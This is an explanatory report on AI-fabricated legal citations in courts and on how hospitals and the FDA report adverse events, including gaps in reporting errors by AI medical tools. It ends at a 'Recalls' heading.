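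Judges make the error too. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the chairman of the US Senate's judiciary committee criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. The database attributes only four US cases a year to judges, but their errors may be the hardest to see, since no one reviews a judge's citations unless a party appeals or complains.

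In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on an Irish blog, quotes at length from a November 2026 Guardian report, which says the reference is understood to have come from an AI answer in an internet search. Somebody who types a case name into a search engine may not think of that as using AI, and so could honestly believe they had nothing to disclose under a rule about AI use.

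The prosecutor's case was the 101st entry in the barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of UK cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the first 100 entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Almost a quarter arose in employment tribunals. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, so these figures are not comparable with Charlotin's. In February 2025 Lee knew of two or three UK cases and expected, wrongly by Lee's own account, that better technology would have largely solved the problem by now.

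### Whether newer models invent fewer cases

Lee's expectation was reasonable, and Liu and colleagues at Princeton University tested it. They wrote 92 drafting requests that resembled filings that had got people into trouble, and gave them to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so self-represented litigants might well have used it. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

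The early models invented about 25% of their citations. The best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%, a statistically significant increase.

Newer models also put more citations into each document, which matters because one fake is enough to get a lawyer sanctioned. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and each is invented independently with the same probability. The chance that the brief contains at least one fake is

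1 − (1 − invention rate)^20

If 1.23% of citations are fake, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake, and a brief with 10 has a 12% chance. At a rate of 6.57%, the chance for a 20-citation brief rises to 74%. These figures treat each citation as independent, but fakes probably cluster in briefs on obscure topics, which would make the true figures lower. The newer models also cited less famous cases, which are harder to check from memory than the landmarks GPT-3.5 mostly cited, which a practising lawyer might recognise.

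The models discussed above date from 2023 to 2025, and the best current ones do much better on a related task. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models legal questions about Thai legislation and counted the sections of law they made up when answering from memory. Gemini 4 Argon made up one of the 3,692 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 made up one of 4,940, and Claude Fable 5.1 made up none of 6,157. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each made up 0.2%. Cheaper models still failed often, and GLM 5.3 Flash made up 14.9%. These rates may not carry over to US briefs, because a country's statutes are a smaller and tidier body of text than millions of American court decisions. They do suggest that a litigant's risk of citing invented law now depends heavily on which model they can afford.

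Citing a real authority for a point it does not support can be just as misleading as citing a fake one. By October 2026, parties had done this in 933 of the database's 2,203 matters. Demir tested language models for this weakness, using short passages from US court opinions that each cited a case. The models had to pick the case's holding (the point of law it decided) from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, the right holding was missing and the correct answer was "none of these". Six models, running with little or no reasoning, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. The six included several 2026 models, but not the strongest ones.

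The errors may be changing form. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. These take longer to catch than fake cases, because someone has to read the opinion rather than just look up the case name. A fall in known incidents could therefore mean that AI makes fewer errors, or that more of them get past the court.

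### Failure to learn, or more use

The rise in US cases from 11 in 2023 to 668 in under seven months of 2026 does not by itself show that the lesson of *Mata* failed, because the count can rise even while people become more careful. Suppose that in one year people file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs and 10% contain an invented citation, which gives 100 cases. A few years later they file 10,000, and thanks to better models and more checking only 5% contain one, which gives 500 cases. To keep the count at 100, the error rate would have had to fall to 1%.

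There is good evidence that AI use in legal work has grown a great deal. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The share with AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. People without lawyers also filed more cases. Their share of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, had long been about 11% but reached 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same rise in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, and found that courts were more likely to dismiss complaints that looked AI-written. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

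The detector figures may be unreliable. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language, and that in one study paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, which partly addresses the concern about false flags but not the one about missed AI text. Researchers at Stanford found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same set of California complaints, depending on its settings. They then calibrated their method on filings from Charlotin's database, where AI use is close to certain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that signs of AI drafting in Santa Clara County rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints they examined in 2026. Every measurement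 shows an increase, though its size is uncertain.

Shah and Levy's figures give a rough idea of how much of the increase in cases comes from greater use of AI. The 668 US cases up to 27 July work out to about 1,170 a year, roughly a hundred times the 2023 figure, while AI-written complaints rose 18-fold. If complaints are a fair guide to other filings, which they may not be, known cases per AI-assisted filing have risen about sixfold.

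It seems more likely that courts and opposing lawyers learned to look for invented citations than that people became six times as careless. A judge who had never heard of ChatGPT might have put a missing case down to a typing error in 2023, but by 2026 the same judge would probably suspect AI at once. The early adopters of 2023 may have been more alert to the technology's faults than later users. But models were inventing a smaller share of their citations by the time those later users arrived, so carelessness would have had to rise more than sixfold to explain the increase. If better detection is the explanation, the lesson of *Mata* did spread, but more to the people who check filings than to those who write them.

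Lawyers are much more likely than self-represented litigants to have heard of *Mata*, so if hearing about it made people careful, lawyers' share of the cases should have shrunk as the total grew. Their share was 40% in 2025 and 38% in the first seven months of 2026, which is at best weak evidence of learning. However, lawyers' AI use may have grown faster than other people's, which could have hidden an improvement.

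Experiments help explain why knowing about a risk changes so little. Scientific American describes one in which researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggle with complex maths. Students warned about the summaries checked them significantly more often. The maths warning made no significant difference, partly because some students already trusted the chatbot's maths and partly because they were short of time. In another experiment, researchers at the Wharton School gave people cash for correct answers and feedback on each item. Both measures reduced but did not eliminate their reliance on faulty AI advice. Lawyers with a filing deadline are also short of time, and they have little reason to check a tool that has been right many times in a row.

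### Separate orders and a rejected rule

No one runs all American courts, so individual judges responded with standing orders, which set rules for all of a judge's cases. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) found that some orders tell lawyers to disclose AI use, some require a person to verify anything AI produced, and many point to Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a filing already vouches that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports their claims. Many orders also don't distinguish chatbots from other AI. Read literally, an order to disclose "any use of AI" would cover an ordinary search on the legal database Westlaw, which has long used AI to rank its results.

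By June 2026, the law firm Ropes & Gray's US tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, listed 145 entries that require disclosure or verification, 357 that advise caution and 5 that prohibit AI. A lawyer who practises in several courts may have to follow a different rule in each.

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a court-wide rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked all the AI-generated text. Many lawyers objected that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024. Less than two years later, the court disciplined a lawyer over invented citations in *Fletcher v. Experian*.

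That does not prove the court wrong. A lawyer who ignores Rule 11 may sign a certificate just as carelessly, and Pfefferkorn expects some to certify that they understand AI's faults and then file fake cases anyway. A certificate might still help a lawyer who intends to check but forgets, because signing it at filing would be a reminder. The fact that lawyers already had a duty to check is therefore not a decisive objection to certificates.

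Several states have since gone further. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. California requires its courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI, including how to deal with invented output. Its State Bar has proposed amending the professional rule on honesty towards courts to include a duty to verify citations. A Texas proposal would require anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Neither the Florida rule nor the Texas proposal is limited to filings written with AI, so they would cover someone like the English prosecutor, who may not have recognised the tool as AI.

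### Larger fines for fewer people

The largest penalties have grown. In April 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. By December a federal court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their fake citations. According to Bloomberg Government, the biggest sums arise because opposing lawyers have learned to ask for the cost of their time. This gives them a reason to check the other side's brief, with no need for a paid public inspector. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from the case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 in costs.

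But the typical offender now seems less likely to pay anything. The share of US decisions with a monetary sanction fell from 19% in 2025 to 9% in the first seven months of 2026, and the share with a disciplinary referral fell from 11% to 3%. These declines seem at odds with Langham's view that the figures show an ongoing crackdown, though courts may still impose sanctions in some of the 2026 cases. Fines also remain modest. The most common range in both years was $1,000 to $5,000, which includes the earlier fine in *Mata*.

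Judges on the same court can disagree about whether to punish invented citations. One brief before the Seventh Circuit contained what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations, some of them hallucinated. The majority only reminded the lawyer to take care. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* notes that the dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those the court had recently imposed on others.

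Fines for invented citations may not deter anyone, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose a lawyer who doesn't check citations has a 10% chance of getting caught, and a lawyer who gets caught has a 20% chance of a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is 0.1 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $100. If checking takes an hour that the lawyer could bill at $300, the fine alone does not make it worthwhile. Public embarrassment and the risk of losing a licence strengthen the deterrent, perhaps by a lot. A court that caught every fake would raise the expected fine to $1,000. Increasing the fine to $50,000 would do the same, but it would ruin the occasional lawyer who had to pay it.

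Software may help catch invented citations in court filings. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. Liu and colleagues built an AI checker and tested it on 1,300 passages, many with planted errors. Using GPT-5, it caught 84.4% of the faulty citations, but it also flagged many sound ones. It did worst on wrong page numbers, catching 52.8% of them. Paywalls were one obstacle, because some of the information it needed is in commercial databases.

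### Looking for a measure that worked

There is no strong evidence that any of these responses works. Cases of invented citations kept rising through 2024 and 2025 while judges issued orders and professional bodies published guidance. The Southern District of Texas issued a standing order on unchecked AI in May 2025, and in July a judge there sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the opposing side had supplied. The lawyer may have written the brief before the order, and one failure is not enough to judge how many others the order prevented.

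The decline during 2026 is the best candidate for a success, but it began too early to be the result of Florida's rule. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. His explanation fits the very low invention rates of the strongest models, and it would mean that developers fixed the product before most users changed their habits. However, Charlotin has developed a citation checker, so he has an interest in technical solutions. Fewer judges may also be writing about fake citations now that the problem is no longer news, in which case some of the decline would only be in the reporting.

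Researchers could test whether verification orders reduce the number of invented citations by comparing judges who issued them with judges who did not. Some judges issued these orders in 2023, others later and many never, often within the same courthouse. The study would measure invented citations per thousand filings before and after each order, in both groups. Lawyers in both groups get access to new AI models at about the same time, so the models would affect both groups alike. The main difficulty is that a judge who issues an order probably also looks harder for violations, so an order that worked could appear to increase invented citations. Running the same automatic checker on every filing from both groups would solve this.

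Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a suggestion by Oliver Roberts that courts should have to report AI-related sanctions to the Administrative Office, which compiles statistics for the federal courts. This would improve the count of such sanctions. Much of what is known about the problem now comes from a database run by one researcher in Paris, who told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that maintaining it was "really starting to feel a bit too much". The Administrative Office already counts civil cases by district and by whether the parties have lawyers, so it could calculate the rate of sanctions as well as the number.

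## How hospitals report adverse events

According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025), American hospitals have used incident reports widely since 1965, both to improve safety and to warn risk managers of possible lawsuits. The reports mainly concern adverse events, in which care or a medical product, rather than the illness, harms a patient. Many reporting systems also accept near misses. Few people outside the hospital ever read the form a nurse fills in after finding a drug error, unlike a public court opinion in which a judge describes an invented citation.

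### What happens to a report

Suppose a nurse is taking a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet when a visitor asks a question. The nurse picks the wrong drug, notices before giving it to the patient, and files a report through the hospital's software. Nurses on one ward at Cedars-Sinai, a 915-bed hospital in Los Angeles, estimated that each report took about ten minutes. Doctors and pharmacists can also file reports, but nurses file most.

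The report goes first to the nurse's manager. At Cedars-Sinai, the ward's leaders do a brief review and may speak to the nurse. A medication safety team also reads every report about drugs, and a group of clinicians grades the harm on a scale from A (circumstances that could cause an error) to I (an error that may have contributed to a death). The nurse's near miss would be a B, because the wrong drug never reached the patient.

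Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues surveyed staff in two Finnish public health and social care regions for *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025). Some managers liked the automatic emails about new reports. Others said that reports often went to the wrong unit, where the right manager could not see them until somebody passed them on. If an outside company was involved in an event, the manager had to contact it separately because it didn't use the software.

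Some events then get a root-cause analysis, in which investigators work backwards from the error to the conditions that made it likely. They might find that the medication cabinet stands in an open area where visitors interrupt nurses all day. Moving the cabinet would protect every nurse on the ward, unlike telling one nurse to concentrate.

A nurse who reports an adverse event may never hear what came of the report. Seferian and colleagues describe such feedback as rare in hospitals. In a survey of Finnish staff, some said that they heard nothing after reporting, that nothing changed, or that discussions of reports turned into blame. Only 117 of the 755 respondents wrote relevant comments, so the survey does not show how common these problems are.

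A report can also go outside the hospital, to a patient safety organisation, a state agency or a national database. Any reply normally goes to the hospital, so the nurse learns of it only if somebody there passes it on.

### Voluntary, mandatory and national systems

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 was meant to encourage hospitals to report adverse events. A hospital may contract with a patient safety organisation, which analyses its reports and advises it. Under the Act, the material that a hospital prepares for and sends to this organisation is confidential and, with limited exceptions, cannot be obtained for use in lawsuits. The Act does not protect the patient's medical record in this way. Participation is voluntary, and patient safety organisations receive no federal money for this work.

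Some patient safety organisations are large enough to spread a lesson widely. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), reports a 2023 survey in which 44 patient safety organisations said they worked with hospitals. The median one had 47 member hospitals and the largest had 946. Nearly all offered training and help with analysing adverse events. In an earlier study, over half of acute care hospitals worked with such an organisation, and nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable.

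But lessons seldom pass from one patient safety organisation to another. The Act also created a national network of databases to combine their reports, but only three organisations sent it data in 2022. The network received 200,110 reports that year, while one organisation told HHS OIG that it collects 500,000 a year. The network accepts reports only in a standard format. About half of the organisations working with hospitals use that format, and some of those have modified it. Members also get little back, because the network mostly publishes broad trends. Some hospitals fear that regulators will see their data, and some doubt that the Act's legal protection will hold up in court.

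HHS OIG suggests that the network could send the same query to every organisation, which would run it on its own data and return only the totals. This would avoid the need for a common format and the transfer of sensitive reports. But it would work best for questions somebody already knows to ask, and a new kind of failure may not have a name yet.

Pennsylvania requires licensed healthcare facilities to report events that harmed patients or could have. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) counts 326,672 reports in 2025, and the state has collected more than 5.8 million since 2004. About 4% describe "serious events", which cause death or an unanticipated injury that needs further care. The rest describe "incidents", which do neither. The reports go to the Patient Safety Authority, an independent state agency that does not regulate hospitals. It publishes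 analyses, and its advisers work with each facility.

Reports of harmless incidents can reveal patterns that reports of serious events alone would not. In Patient Safety Beat's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, the authority's research director describes a study of falls on the day a patient goes home. These falls were more than two and a half times as likely to cause serious injury as falls at other times. The authority could calculate this only because it also had reports of harmless falls. If staff are less likely to report a harmless fall when the patient is about to leave, falls on the last day will look more dangerous than they are.

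England's National Health Service (NHS) runs a national reporting service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, which fully replaced an older database in 2024. Staff usually record an event in their own hospital's software, which sends a copy to the national service. A national team checks the records for new or neglected risks and can send a safety alert to every hospital concerned.

| | US patient safety organisations | Pennsylvania | England |
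|---|---|---|---|
| Must hospitals take part? | No | Yes, under state law | The NHS expects it |
| Who receives the reports? | An organisation the hospital chooses | One state agency | One national service |
| What comes back? | Advice and training for members | Published analyses and advisers | National alerts and data |
| Where do lessons tend to stop? | At the edge of the membership | At the state border, unless others read the analyses | In the volume of reports |

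Hospitals do not always report adverse events when the law requires it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) traced 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded internally. State rules required hospitals to report eight of them, but they had reported only one. Two of the seven unreported events had contributed to deaths. Federal rules covered nine events, and hospitals had reported four of those. These numbers are small, and the inspector general thinks confusion over the rules explains part of the gap. In one case, staff believed a patient had arrived with an infection, but reviewers concluded that it had developed in the hospital.

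Hospitals may also have to describe the same event several times. A leader of one patient safety organisation told HHS OIG that its members already send data on falls to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, which uses the data to adjust payments. The organisation needs different information to help prevent falls, so its members have to collect a second set of data.

### Measuring what the reports miss

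To find out how much harm a reporting system misses, researchers need a separate way to find the harm. For HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), nurses and medical coders screened the records of 780 randomly chosen Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Doctors then read the suspicious cases in full and identified 302 harm events. The inspector general asked each hospital whether its incident reporting systems contained the event. The hospitals answered for 293 events and had reports of 40 of those, or 14%.

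The hospitals had reports of only two of the 18 events in the sample that killed or permanently disabled a patient. According to hospital administrators, staff probably did not see 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report but did not report this time. Staff reported every fall but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at one moment in front of a witness, while an infection develops over days. Errors in AI risk scores may go unreported as infections do, because a wrong score looks just like a right one.

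The 14% could be too low, because hospitals were looking for two-year-old reports and may have hesitated to hand them over. But other studies have also found that most adverse events go unreported. In a 2011 study, Classen and colleagues reviewed 795 patient records from three US hospitals using the Global Trigger Tool, a list of clues, such as an order for an antidote, that a record needs closer reading. They found 354 of the 393 adverse events identified by any method this way, while the hospitals' voluntary reports contained four. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies covered a different channel, reports to outside bodies about harmful drug reactions. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

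The newest national figures seem much better. HHS OIG repeated its study with patients discharged in October 2018, and the results came out in July 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of the 266 events hospitals responded about, they had missed 49% and captured 35%, while the status of the other 16% was unclear. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* calls this an improvement on the 86% missed in the earlier study.

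Some of that improvement comes from a broader definition. The 2012 report covered incident reporting systems, while the later one also included other surveillance systems. Hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). They may therefore have become better at finding harm without nurses and doctors becoming more willing to report it.

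| | Patients leaving in October 2008 | Patients leaving in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events with a hospital response | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 40 | 94 |
| Investigated | 28 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Followed by a change | 5 | 11 |

In the first study, 14% of events entered a reporting system, the hospital investigated 70% of those, and 18% of the investigations led to a change of policy. This means that 1.7% of all events led to a change of policy. The equivalent figure for 2018 is at least 4%, but it includes smaller changes such as staff training. Both figures count only changes at the hospital where the harm occurred.

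A rough comparison suggests that Pennsylvania's system also misses many events. The 770 Medicare patients in the 2018 sample experienced 299 harm events, or about 78 per 1,000 patient days, assuming an average stay of five days. Pennsylvania's hospitals made 32 reports per 1,000 patient days in 2025. If 4% of those described serious events, the hospitals reported about 1.3 serious events per 1,000 patient days. The Medicare patients were mostly older, and the inspector general counted known side effects that Pennsylvania's definition may exclude. Those differences could account for much of the sixtyfold gap, but probably not all of it.

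### Why a safer hospital may file more reports

Reports can rise because staff report a larger share of errors, which Jones says is the usual explanation. The editorial *Incident reporting and patient safety* calls monthly counts largely uninformative, except as a measure of how willing staff are to report.

A hospital that hears about near misses can also fix a fault before it hurts anyone. Suppose each error has a 1% chance of harming a patient, and staff report each error with a fixed probability, whether or not it does harm. The chance that the fault harms somebody by the time of the first report is

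harm rate ÷ [1 − (1 − harm rate) × (1 − reporting rate)]

The chance is about 17% if staff report 5% of errors and about 5% if they report 20%. This assumes that the first report leads to a repair, since more reporting protects people only if someone acts on the reports.

More reports are therefore a good sign only if staff are reporting new problems or the hospital is fixing old ones. It is hard to tell from Pennsylvania's figures whether either is happening. Reports rose 3.6% in 2025, but the preliminary reporting rate in hospitals fell by 0.5 per 1,000 patient days. Reports of serious events rose 2.4%, while those involving the greatest harm fell 5.8%. Kepner and Jones warn that such changes may reflect differences in reporting rather than in care.

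### Whether hospitals collect too much

Carl Macrae, then a psychologist at the University of Oxford, objected to efforts to collect more reports in *The problem with incident reporting* (2015). He argued that healthcare had spent 15 years building online forms, classification schemes and analytical tools, and had neglected investigating events and changing practice. Patient Safety Learning wrote in its summary of the article that "we collect too much and do too little".

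Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in figures from England's old national database. Hospitals already know that patients fall, so another short report of a fall adds little. There are also too many reports to read carefully. Reading all 1.7 million at five minutes each would take about 142,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 90 people, not counting any time spent investigating the events.

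Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens replied that more advanced analysis of reports can uncover the causes of common events and show which ones deserve investigation. Their argument has become stronger since 2015 because language models can now read reports far faster than people can, although they cannot recover a cause that the nurse never wrote down. Jones's team already uses AI models to group reports by theme. Jones expects language models to find ideas that a keyword search misses, such as staff working around a faulty procedure, which people describe in many different ways. Few of the authority's reports so far involve AI in patient care.

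Others agree about the problem but would change the purpose of the systems. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) summarises an article that argues for focusing on learning within each healthcare provider. A ward can investigate its own dispensing cabinet better than a national office can. But under a purely local system, other hospitals get no warning.

Large collections are also the only way to see some rare errors. According to the Patient Safety Authority's *Analysis of Serious Medication Error Events Reported to PA-PSRS in 2025* (2026), 82 facilities reported 303 serious medication errors that year, an average of fewer than four each, which is too few for one facility to learn much from. With reports from across the state, the authority could see that 47% of the serious errors involved drugs with a high risk of harm, such as insulin, compared with 15%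 of the harmless ones. This suggests that Macrae's criticism applies better to repeated reports of ordinary falls than to reports of unusual drug errors.

NHS England has since moved closer to Macrae's position. In 2022 it published a framework that lets hospitals choose most of the events they investigate, instead of requiring a full investigation of every event above a set level of harm. The framework aims for fewer but better investigations.

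### Testing a system that reports back

The SAFE Loop is an attempt to apply similar ideas on the ward. Nurses and their managers choose one problem, such as errors at the dispensing cabinet. The nurses learn to write more useful reports and spend a few months reporting that problem in particular. Investigators then look for causes, the ward's leaders choose a remedy, and every nurse receives a summary of the findings and planned changes.

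The first test took place on two Cedars-Sinai wards in early 2019. Reports rose from an average of four a week to ten, and near misses rose from 6% to 47% of reports. The test had no comparison group, and the researchers had picked wards with interested leaders and engaged staff.

In the second test, on another ward in 2022, medication reports from nurses fell from 48 in the six months before the test to 41 in the six months during it. Reports about the dispensing cabinet, the problem the nurses had chosen, fell from 18 to 8. Seferian and colleagues suspect that nurses told the visiting researchers about problems instead of writing reports, though errors may have become rarer.

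Among reports with a severity grade, the share of near misses fell from 36% (10 of 28) in the first test to 27% (8 of 30) in this one, using the first test's definition. When the researchers also counted errors that reached a patient without causing harm, as they did this time, the share rose from 79% to 83%. Both tests had too few reports for either change to mean much.

Investigators identified 21 factors that contributed to the cabinet errors. Seventeen came up only in interviews, one only in a written report and three in both. Interruptions at the cabinet were so common that nurses no longer thought to report them. Such omissions support Macrae's case for investigation and limit what another hospital can learn from any database of written reports, however good the software.

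The investigators also asked two patient safety organisations what they knew about such errors and received eight relevant documents. This outside knowledge reached the ward only because the investigators went looking for it. The ward's leaders put up a "quiet zone" sign and deferred non-urgent calls while nurses were giving out the morning drugs. The process took so much staff time that Seferian and colleagues think a hospital may be able to use it for only a few problems a year.

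Neither test could show whether patients were safer, and there is little evidence on this for hospital reporting in general. Aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries have long used incident reports successfully, but they investigate more systematically than hospitals do. Sehgal describes the effect of healthcare reporting systems as mixed. HHS OIG found studies in which individual patient safety organisations had helped their members, but little research on whether the programme as a whole makes patients safer. Its own reviews found harm in 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients in 2008 and 25% in 2018. This small drop does not suggest a large benefit, although nobody knows what the rate would have been without reporting.

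A larger trial of the SAFE Loop could provide better evidence. It randomly assigned 20 Cedars-Sinai wards to the programme or the usual system, and Seferian and colleagues knew of no earlier randomised trial of a way to improve hospital incident reporting. Cedars-Sinai's *U.S. Funds Effort to Improve Incident Reporting* says the trial will measure how often medication events occur. The researchers will need to count those events without relying on staff reports, because the programme may increase reporting. The trial's registry entry gave July 2025 as the planned completion date. Seferian and colleagues published the two early tests in a journal in March 2026, but the trial's results do not seem to have appeared yet.

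## AI errors in hospitals and medical devices

Systems for reporting faulty medical equipment work best when the equipment visibly breaks. The Patient Safety Authority (2025) describes such a case in a newsletter. At about 10 p.m. on a Sunday, a nurse noticed that a pager was receiving no alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. The nurse sent it a test page, which never arrived, then found that every other pager on the unit had failed too. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed. Engineers restarted the system, and the alarms were working again by 12:30 a.m.

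A nurse who doubts a patient's sepsis score has no equivalent of the test page to check it with, and one patient's outcome seldom shows whether the model is working well.

### Errors without a malfunction

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if 100 patients all score 80% and only 30 have the disease, the device is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often the disease occurs.

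Ten patients could be enough to reveal an error that large. If the 80% scores were correct, the chance that three or fewer of the ten had the disease would be about 0.09%. But the ten patients may have ten different doctors, each of whom sees one unsurprising result. To find the error, someone has to compare scores with diagnoses across patients, and an incident report normally covers a single event.

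A model can also get worse while its software stays the same, because the patients or their treatment change. This is called drift. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the model gives 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alerts are correct. If the disease becomes half as common, it gives 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so only 30% are correct. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose alerts became less reliable over time. Babic and colleagues note that drift does not count as an adverse event under federal rules, so nobody can report it as one.

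When a bad prediction leads to harm, the clinician may take the blame. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a systematically biased AI system cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this effect. If one of the clinicians had misdiagnosed a real patient, the incident report would probably have described a doctor's mistake, and the hospital might have retrained the doctor and kept using the model.

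A tool's faults can also go unreported when clinicians distrust it. Babic and colleagues imagine emergency doctors who find a triage tool useless and ignore it, so nobody has a reason to file a report. Jones, the Patient Safety Authority's research director, asked in Patient Safety Beat whether a clinician rejecting an unsuitable recommendation counts as an event. Many clinicians may see such rejections as a normal part of working with AI.

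### What manufacturers and hospitals must report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

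Hospitals have narrower reporting duties. Under the same federal regulation, a hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It has the same deadline for a serious injury, but normally reports that only to the manufacturer. It does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Individual doctors and nurses can report to the FDA voluntarily.

The FDA publishes medical device reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, which anyone can search. One hospital can therefore learn about a failure at another through the manufacturer and the FDA, but only if the hospital where the failure happened connects the harm to the device and the other hospital searches the database.

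Many AI tools fall outside this system. According to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), the FDA has authority over AI that qualifies as a medical device, including certain tools that support clinical decisions. It has no authority over many administrative and documentation tools, some of which no federal rule covers. The paper also describes uncertainty about how the rules treat tools that hospitals build for themselves.

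The gap includes some of the most familiar products, such as ambient scribes, which listen to appointments and draft doctors' notes. In ECRI's 2026 survey, respondents encountered scribes more often than any other AI tool (37%), followed by clinical chatbots and decision support built into health records (31% each). A scribe that writes down the wrong dose could hurt a patient as badly as a faulty drug pump, but its developer may have no duty to report the error to the FDA.

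### What the device reports contain

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports from 2010 to 2023. They linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared through its 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to ones already on the market. That is an average of 67 reports a year for the whole set.

A laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone (275) together account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues attribute more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices. That figure looks too high, because the four largest product codes in their own breakdown account for 776 reports, or 82%. Either way, MAUDE contains almost no information about most AI devices.

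The AI reports also had more missing information than reports on medical devices generally.

| | AI devices | Medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a malfunction | 91% | 77% |
| Date of the event missing | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation missing | 30% | 13% |
| Location of the event missing | 100% | 90% |

Leaving the location out of a failure report matters more for an AI model than for a pump, because the model's accuracy depends on the patients it is used on. A hospital in rural Georgia, for example, cannot tell from these reports whether a failure happened among patients like its own.

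The labels can also mislead. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death. Both involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither family's account implicated the device. In another case, a heart scan analysis was wrongly negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. Many of the reports about the glucose monitor described user errors, such as using expired test strips. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Babic and colleagues suggest that some manufacturers may have many reports because they are unusually diligent about filing them. Without figures on how often people use each device, nobody can tell whether a high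 number of reports reflects a diligent manufacturer or a dangerous device.

### Recalls

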